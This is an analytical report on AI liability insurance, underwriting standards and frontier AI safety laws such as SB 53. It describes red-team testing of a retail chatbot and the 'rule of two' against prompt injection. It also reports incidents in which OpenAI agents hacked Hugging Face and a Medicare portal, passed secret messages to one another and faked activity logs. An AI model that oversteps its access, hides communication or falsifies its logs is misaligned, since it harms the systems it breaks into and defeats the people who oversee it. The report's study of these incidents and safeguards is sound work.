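There are some signs that insurers have started to exclude generative AI from liability coverage. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion "records" in force in August. That figure is hard to interpret because a record could stand for one policy or for a form that an insurer attaches to many. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that Verisk's exclusion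 was already on thousands of general liability policies. A few thousand policies would still be few compared with the millions of American businesses that buy liability insurance.

About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a company's ordinary policy reaches its limit. Suppose the retailer has $1 million of ordinary cover and a $10 million umbrella policy that excludes AI. If the fire costs $5 million, the ordinary insurer pays $1 million and the retailer has to pay the other $4 million itself.

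Many companies may not know that they have lost cover, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company helps underwriters assess AI risk, in an interview in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). She has a commercial interest in the problem, but others in the industry share some of her concern. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

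### Why insurers find AI hard to price

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, rated generative AI on nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982 for deciding whether a risk is insurable. CSIS summarises the result inconsistently. In one place it lists loss frequency among the three criteria that AI fails, and in another it lists the average loss amount instead. The original summary by the Geneva Association (2025) gives these three main problems:

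- the largest possible loss is too big
- the average loss is too big
- customers know much more about their own AI than insurers do

Loss frequency is a lesser problem because the Geneva Association (2026) expects enough losses in the medium term to estimate how often they occur. The association calls its ratings "inherently subjective" and offers them as a basis for discussion.

Individual losses vary enormously. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline about 800 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. An average of cases like these would not help an insurer set a retailer's premium.

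The total number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978%, or almost elevenfold, from 2021 to 2025, according to Testudo, which sells insurance against such lawsuits. Few businesses used generative AI in 2021, so the starting number was probably tiny. Wolfe Research estimated that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, 140% more than the year before. The Stanford AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than in 2024.

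Businesses' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, so lawsuits may have grown more slowly than use. But people often sue long after the harm, so some lawsuits over what AI did in 2025 have probably not been filed yet. Patent claims, which challenge how AI systems are built, make up 11.9% of the cases and matter more to developers than to a retailer with a chatbot. Copyright claims make up another 11.2%, and privacy and similar claims 10.2%. Insurers cannot tell from these figures how much the defendants eventually paid.

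An insurer can do little about how large a loss could be except limit what it will pay, but it can learn more about a customer's AI by testing it. The Geneva Association suggests that insurers make audits, outside certification and incident reports conditions of cover.

### Insurers that cover AI on conditions

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 through a product called aiSure. A company that sells an AI tool might guarantee to a bank that the tool will screen mortgage applications with 95% accuracy. If accuracy falls to 92%, the company owes the bank compensation, which Munich Re covers. The bank does not have to prove that anyone was careless. CSIS reports that Munich Re covers a real mortgage-screening tool and did its own evaluation of it.

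The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in San Francisco, insures AI agents. It ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it wrote.

| | Munich Re's aiSure | AIUC |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer must show | That its AI can reach an agreed accuracy or error rate in one defined use | That its agent has the safeguards AIUC-1 requires and reaches minimum test scores |
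| Who tests it | Munich Re | Outside evaluators, with tests every three months |
| What the insurance pays for | Compensation the customer owes its own buyers when performance falls below the agreed level | Claims over failures such as invented facts or leaked data |
| Limit per customer | Within the $25 million to $50 million at which CSIS says specialist AI cover tops out | $50 million |

Several other insurers sell some form of AI cover:

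- Armilla covers AI that underperforms, invents facts or breaks regulations, up to $25 million per customer.
- Testudo has covered lawsuits against medium and large companies that use generative AI since January 2026.
- CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.
- Beazley's underwriters ask a set of questions about how a company governs its AI, and make the answers a condition of cover.

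Some of this cover excludes companies that only use other firms' AI. AXA XL's cyber policies can include generative AI, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so a retailer that pays for ChatGPT would not qualify. CSIS suggests that insurers find it easier to cover a company that controls its model, because they can check how the company trained and tested it.

AIUC, Armilla and Testudo are managing general agents, which design, price and sell policies on behalf of other insurers. Lloyd's insurers back Armilla's cover, for example. These backers pay most or all of the claims, though an agent that asks too little of its customers loses future business if its backers withdraw. This weakens the argument that the company setting the conditions will be careful because it pays for the mistakes.

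### What AIUC-1 requires

The AIUC-1 standard covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents that businesses deploy. To keep an agent from inventing facts, for example, a company must use specific safeguards, such as citations that users can see and filters that check answers against reliable source material. The agent must then reach minimum scores in tests that outside evaluators run every three months. AIUC revises the standard just as often.

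Other standards require less detail. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention invented facts. It requires companies to define and document how they check their systems, but sets no minimum scores. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework does mention invented facts and suggests safeguards, but these are voluntary.

Trout and colleagues, who make this comparison, acknowledge that AIUC-1 changes often and is more rigid and burdensome than its rivals. Three of them, including Trout, work for AIUC. They disclose this and say they judged every standard by the same criteria, using only its published text.

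AIUC-1 has no requirements for the developer that supplies the underlying model. A retailer could meet the standard with a well-designed chatbot built on a model whose developer had neglected safety. The retailer can block dangerous questions about wiring, but it can't make the developer protect the model's weights from theft or test whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

### How an insurer might assess one chatbot

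*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al., July 2026) sets out how an insurer should deal with a customer that uses AI, from application to claim. Much of it is a proposal, and Trout and colleagues say thorough AI underwriting still takes a lot of manual work. Suppose the hardware retailer applies to insure a chatbot that answers questions and can issue refunds.

In its questionnaire, the insurer asks whether customers use the chatbot directly, whether it can act or only recommend, and when a human steps in. It also asks who manages the company's AI risk and whether that person can explain the company's main safeguards. The company must also provide test results, incident logs and an emergency plan.

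A good manager should know the "rule of two", under which an agent may have at most two of these abilities:

1. reading material from untrusted sources
2. seeing private data
3. communicating with the outside world or making important changes inside the company

An agent with all three abilities could read a malicious message, follow its instructions and send customers' data to a thief. The retailer's chatbot breaks the rule because it reads whatever customers type, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The insurer could require a human to approve refunds and any replies that contain private data.

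Evaluators first test the chatbot with ordinary questions and count its mistakes, which helps the insurer estimate how often it will fail. Then a red team tries to make it fail, for example by persuading it to reveal another customer's order or pay a refund the company doesn't owe. This helps the insurer estimate how bad a failure could be. The red team should keep trying over a long conversation, because a model that refuses a request at first may agree by the tenth message.

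**Price.** Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

$$\text{Premium}=\frac{\text{severity}\times\text{probability}\times\text{exposure}\times\text{system}\times\text{sector}\times\text{accumulation}}{1-\text{profit margin}}$$

Severity is the average cost of a claim, probability is the chance of a claim per use, and exposure is the number of uses. The next two factors adjust for the design of the system and the business it works in. The last allows for correlated losses.

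Suppose the chatbot has 2 million conversations a year and makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000, which is 2,000 serious mistakes a year. If one in 500 of those leads to a claim, the insurer can expect four claims, which would cost $80,000 at $20,000 each. The insurer might then multiply by 0.9 because the chatbot hands difficult questions to staff, by 0.8 because retail is a fairly safe sector, and by 1.25 for accumulation. That gives $72,000, and a profit margin of 10% of the premium brings the premium to $80,000.

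If a better filter halved the number of serious mistakes, the premium would fall to $40,000. The retailer would save money overall if that filter cost less than $40,000 a year.

However, the tests measure only the rate of mistakes, so the insurer still has to guess how many mistakes will lead to claims. If one mistake in 100 leads to a claim, and not one in 500 as the insurer assumed, it should have charged $400,000. It can correct such errors only by collecting claims data over time.

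**Monitoring.** The evaluators repeat their tests every few months. If the chatbot fails, the insurer gives the retailer time to fix it. If the retailer doesn't, the insurer charges more or refuses to renew. Trout and colleagues hope developers will eventually give insurers data on which model version a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on, and how often its agents take important actions. If a shopping chatbot began giving financial advice, the insurer could find out before anyone sued.

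**Claim.** After the fire, technical experts contain the problem, perhaps by restoring an earlier version of the chatbot. An adjuster then reads the logs to find out what the customer asked, what the chatbot answered and what went wrong.

The cause matters because Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to limit correlated losses by excluding losses caused by faults in the developer's model. To check for such a fault, the adjuster might ask the model the customer's question without the retailer's instructions and software. If the model gives the same dangerous answer, the insurer may refuse to pay. The retailer could then have to pay for the fire, even if it had passed every test and paid for a year of cover.

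The retailer may also be unable to recover the money from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit the company's liability to a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the retailer had paid $60,000 for the year and the fire cost $600,000, it could recover at most a tenth of its loss under those terms. OpenAI does promise to protect business customers against some intellectual property claims, but that promise would not cover a fire.

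### Comparing 55 threats with 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the market offers. It checks 55 threats, such as invented facts, stolen data and deepfake fraud, against 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products offer AI cover, six are older kinds of policy such as cyber, and six are exclusions. Three people independently rated all 1,430 combinations using public material, then settled their disagreements by discussion. AI models helped find sources and check consistency.

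| Public position | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 6.4% |
| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | 67.8% |

Insurers claim to cover the threat in 52.7% of the 461 combinations where they take a position. Leung and colleagues call this an upper limit because they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and the contract may add conditions or remove some of the cover.

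The percentage also depends heavily on which products the researchers chose. More than half of the 26 were chosen because they offer AI cover, and a start-up's policy with few buyers counts as much as a form that any American insurer can adopt. The researchers read the wording narrowly, so they count AIUC's policy as covering 44 threats and Verisk's exclusions as excluding only three. They acknowledge that Verisk's forms could exclude many more in practice. So the 52.7% does not mean that a typical company has cover for half of its AI risks.

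The study is more useful for comparing coverage of different threats. Insurers say that nine products cover copyright and similar infringement, and that eight cover invented facts. None is said to cover losses from employees who use AI tools without permission, and none covers the combined losses when one developer's fault affects many insurers' customers at once.

Leung and colleagues also looked at the dangerous combination of abilities that the rule of two is meant to prevent. They found no product that clearly covered or excluded it, and nothing in the insurers' public material suggested that insurers charged more for it. Insurers might ask about it privately, but if they do not, they are missing a design fault that a customer could fix before anyone exploits it.

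### Have these demands made AI safer?

So far, there is much more evidence about what insurers require than about the effects of those requirements. No insurer appears to have published failure rates for AI systems before and after the systems met its conditions.

The tests probably help sometimes. If a red team gets a chatbot to reveal customers' orders, and the company has to fix the fault to keep its certificate, that chatbot becomes safer. But the company might have found the fault anyway, and companies that volunteer for an audit are probably already more careful than average. Companies may also learn to pass the standard tests without making their systems much more reliable on other questions.

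AIUC could provide better evidence by publishing the first scores of every company that applied, including those that gave up, and later retesting them all with questions they had not seen. If the companies that continued improved much more than similar companies that gave up, the demands probably caused some of the improvement.

The controls that cyber insurers already require may do little to reduce AI risks. Kenneally told Hinton that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells an alternative to those controls, so the exact figure deserves caution, but the general point is reasonable, since a second login code, for example, does not stop a chatbot from giving bad electrical advice.

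Demand for the new cover is also uncertain. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But Kenneally says most companies have not bought a separate AI policy, and a contributor from the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine wrote in the association's assessment that demand was still limited.

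### What companies learn from exclusions

A blanket exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies. The retailer loses the same cover whether it has tested its chatbot on thousands of electrical questions or none. The insurer doesn't lower the retailer's premium for using a better filter or advise it on which one to buy.

But an exclusion can still make a company more careful, because a company that must cover its own losses has more reason to prevent them. This works only if the company knows about the exclusion and has enough assets to pay damages if it is sued.

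The company can also stop using AI, but this is safer only if the replacement makes fewer mistakes. Avoiding AI altogether is difficult because ordinary office software now includes it. Under wording as broad as Berkley's, removing the chatbot would not be enough if staff still used AI to write reports.

Insurers could make exclusions more useful by adding exceptions. According to the Big "I", Insuraviews expects some insurers to restore cover for AI that a customer discloses and lets others audit. The retailer could then get its fire cover back by having its chatbot tested.

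## Do legal requirements change what AI developers do?

So far, laws written for AI developers have had a clearer effect on what the companies publish than on how they build or release models. Most of these laws are very new. As of December 2026, developers have to obey two of the main ones, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

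### What the laws require

The three American laws cover nearly the same companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents too, but the main fines apply only to large ones. The EU's strictest duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). None of the duties in the table applies to a business that only uses someone else's model.

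The state columns follow the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
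| What the developer publishes | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same | A summary of its training data |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", for the largest models |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general and the emergency management agency | European Commission |
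| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The EU requires developers of the largest models to test them, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft.

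The American laws let developers set their own safety standards. Each law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise on each. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune. The company must then follow what it wrote.

Illinois also requires an audit. The auditor may read unredacted documents, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. CSIS and JD Supra's *From Transparency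 to Oversight* describe New York as requiring them too, but the final text of New York's law does not.

### Did SB 53 change developers' safety frameworks?

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described it in a California State Senate press release as codifying those commitments. The law therefore can't be credited with frameworks that existed before 2026. It could be credited if a developer without a framework published its first one, but China's Z.ai, the clearest case of such a developer, still had none in June 2026 and may earn too little for the law to cover it.

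OpenAI offers a better test. In May 2026 it published a second framework to meet its legal duties, in addition to its older Preparedness Framework. In the new one, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control. So the law probably made OpenAI commit to assessing a danger it had not formally covered. European law may have had more influence than California's SB 53, because the EU's code of practice for the largest models includes the same four categories, while SB 53 does not mention manipulation.

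OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, all without publishing any of the tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did publish tests under the older framework, which put Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks, and it says it is confident it complies with SB 53. It may also have assessed loss of control privately. But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it makes under its framework, and their results, by the day it releases a model. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI published a better promise because of the law and then did not keep it.

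The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of whether a model could do this.

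This dispute points to a weakness in the law. A company can be fined for breaking its own rules, but vague rules are hard to enforce, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring the company to publicly justify any material change within 30 days. New York's law may do more, since it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

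California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the Codex complaint.

### Why the Hugging Face hack did not count

SB 53's duty to report incidents had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. On 10 August a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law requires reports of only four kinds of incident:

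- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale at Hugging Face.

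The fourth kind is less clear-cut. METR's investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the hack, but would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

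New York and Illinois copied these definitions, so their 72-hour deadline would not help with a similar hack. California's legislature may have chosen this limit on purpose. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. The law's whistleblower protections still cover a theft of model weights that damages only property, but its reporting requirements do not.

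Outsiders cannot count the reports developers have filed, because SB 53 exempts those reports from public records requests. The state's first yearly summary of the reports, with company names removed, is due from 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### Disclosure without a legal duty

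Companies disclosed much more about misbehaving agents in 2026 than before, mostly for reasons other than SB 53. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI admitted responsibility days later. Anthropic and Meta then described incidents of their own. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). By then OpenAI was under investigation, and reporters were looking for more cases.

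OpenAI also controlled how much outsiders could learn. It let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, though it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. An official with the power to demand records would not have to accept such terms.

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The American reporting laws would not have prevented this delay. They are unlikely to cover a breach that injures nobody, and SB 53 lets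 California pass reports to the federal government and state agencies but does not mention foreign governments.

The hack did change OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also want California to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Judged by that purpose, the law has a serious gap, because its reporting duty did not cover the first major incident.

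### What a fine would cost

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is therefore

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000}{\$50{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.00002=0.002\%$$

of a year's revenue. OpenAI takes in that much every ten and a half minutes. For someone who earns $60,000 a year, the equivalent fine would be $1.20.

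If a court agreed with the Midas Project about the missing risk tiers and counted each of the four categories for each of the three models as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $12 million, or 0.024% of OpenAI's annual revenue.

A small fine can be enough to make a company do something cheap. If a report takes $200,000 of staff time, a company that expects to be caught will write it to avoid a $1 million fine. Delaying a model's release is much more expensive. OpenAI earns about $137 million a day, so if a day's delay cost it 1% of that, it would lose more than the maximum fine. We should therefore expect SB 53 to affect documents more than release dates, which is roughly what has happened so far.

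New York's original law would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The larger fine would be 0.06% of OpenAI's revenue. New York also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The state's new AI office may matter more, because it can write further rules on reporting.

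The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would come to $1.5 billion for a company with OpenAI's revenue, 1,500 times California's limit. That could exceed the cost of some delays. But the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What could matter more than the fine

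A court can order a company to change a product, and the change may cost far more than $1 million. SB 53 provides only for fines against developers, but the state can also use its other laws. California's unfair competition law, for example, lets the attorney general seek a court order and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 customers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million.

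California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone furthest in using these powers. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (quoted in Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Although OpenAI did not have to report the hack, it now has to defend its safeguards in court. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the investigation, but it also had commercial reasons for doing so.

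Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages. If the states win, the usual remedies would include changes to ChatGPT as well as money.

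The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reports that Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, but its investigation may affect model design more than SB 53 does.

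There is some direct evidence that the law can change a product. After people used xAI's chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, xAI said in January that it had added measures to refuse such requests and was blocking the images where they were illegal. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta was still investigating the company in February. Public anger may explain why xAI acted at all, but the law must have partly determined where it blocked the images.

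Investors also give developers a reason to avoid breaking these laws. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November. If news of a violation lowered its share price by 0.1%, its shareholders would lose about $1.75 billion. Shareholders can also sue a listed company for misleading them if it hides a serious problem. But investors care most about harm to the business, and may ignore a missing risk tier.

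Victims can also use the published documents in lawsuits. New York and Illinois do not let private individuals sue over violations of their laws, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines. But a hospital that sued a developer for negligence after a cyberattack could point to a test that the developer promised in its framework and then skipped.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the clause protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not mention outside evaluators, so it would probably not have covered the contacts with METR that Tomek Korbak says led to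 him losing his job at OpenAI.

### Federal control without a licensing law

The federal government changed developers' conduct much faster than California did, without a new statute. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

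A withdrawal costs far more than a state fine. A developer with OpenAI's revenue would lose about $260 million if its sales fell 10% for 19 days, the length of Anthropic's withdrawal.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's approach amounts to licensing in practice. The strongest reason to agree is that, after Anthropic's experience, releasing a powerful model without the government's approval is risky, even though no law requires that approval. But a proper licensing law would also tell developers what they had to show, how long officials could take and how to appeal. A company that knew the standard could prepare by adding the right safeguards during training. Without a known standard, it may put that effort into staying on good terms with officials instead.

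It is also unclear whether the federal intervention made any model safer. The withdrawal kept two models away from customers for almost three weeks. To judge the effect on safety, outsiders would need to know what worried the government and what Anthropic changed before 1 July. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information.

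The Trump administration has relied on voluntary rules and investigations at the same time. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies began adopting President Trump's self-regulatory safety framework in the autumn, while the FTC was expanding its investigation. If developers become more careful in the next year, it will be hard to tell whether the voluntary rules or the investigations were responsible.

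### Should federal law override the states?

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the states have written most of the binding duties on frontier developers. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the proposal failed that July, according to the California Department of Justice. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a later White House executive order that aimed to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The order does not cancel any state law by itself, so the administration would still have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

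Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state frontier laws so similar that they form a national standard in practice. They differ mainly in the reporting deadline and the Illinois audit, and a developer could satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Supporters of a federal override argue that companies cannot reasonably follow a different law in every state, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". That argument is stronger for the many other state laws on matters such as hiring and chatbots than for the frontier laws.

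Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Few developers could give up all three markets, so the states have leverage over them. Bonta doubts that Congress would pass anything to replace the states' laws, because Congress has been deadlocked over data protection for years. Representative Ro Khanna opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, but still thinks the federal government should regulate AI and wants a national AI safety institute to do it.

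In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. That standard looks harder to meet than Amodei's public proposal, which would let the government block a model after an outside assessment.

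Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, the company called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic may simply have drafted the clause badly, but a company that helps write a federal law can gain a lot from replacing stricter state rules, even if it sincerely wants regulation.

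A federal law could set common rules while keeping the requirements the states have added. All three states already let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, if the state approves it. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires outside audits at least as strict as its own. If Congress overrode the state laws during 2027 without enacting similar rules, the Illinois audit requirement would end before any audit had begun.

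## Who can insure and prevent the largest AI losses?

OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, according to CSIS. That is just over two days of its current revenue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The settlement covered nearly half a million books at about $3,000 each, and all of those claims came from one company's decisions about where to get its training data.

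Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for an AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added in its prospectus that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to prevent shareholders from later suing them for hiding one, so these warnings are not forecasts. But insurers already avoid such losses. Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

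Anthropic could pay for most accidents itself. It had $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and it raised more in November. But it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and Sellers reports that it has promised to reimburse some other parties' losses without limit. After a disaster, customers might leave and suppliers might demand payment while victims were suing. The victims could not count on the $131 billion or collect more than the company had.

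### Why ordinary insurance cannot cover the largest losses

Suppose an insurer promises one developer up to $10 billion, and there is a 1% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. Its expected loss is $100 million a year. But it has to be able to pay $10 billion at any time, so it needs investors to put up roughly that much capital. If they want an extra 5% a year for the risk of losing it, that adds $500 million and brings the premium to $600 million, six times the expected loss. An insurer with thousands of unrelated house policies avoids this problem because the same capital can back all of them.

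Trout heard similar prices from insurers, who would charge about 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover. He expects hardly anyone would sell cover much above $500 million.

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer and still lose money when that developer's model fails. If a flaw in one model cost a million businesses $100,000 each, the total would be $100 billion, and many of those businesses would claim on their own policies. Trout estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together have around $1.1 trillion in available capital. They could in principle pay $100 billion, but the same capital also has to cover hurricanes, house fires and car crashes. Spreading policies across places and industries does not help with this kind of correlated loss, because a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Singapore may use the same model.

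The largest possible loss is also unclear. A fire can destroy a building and perhaps its neighbours, so an insurer can estimate the most it could cost. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a model that helps someone start a pandemic. The insurer can cap its own loss with a policy limit, but the victims or the government must bear the rest.

### Why a captive insurer adds little

Google and Microsoft already own captive insurers, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A developer could put $2 billion into one and truthfully say that it had $2 billion of cover. This might ensure that the money was available to victims, but it would still come from the developer. If a $50 billion judgment bankrupted the developer, the captive would add nothing beyond what the developer had put into it.

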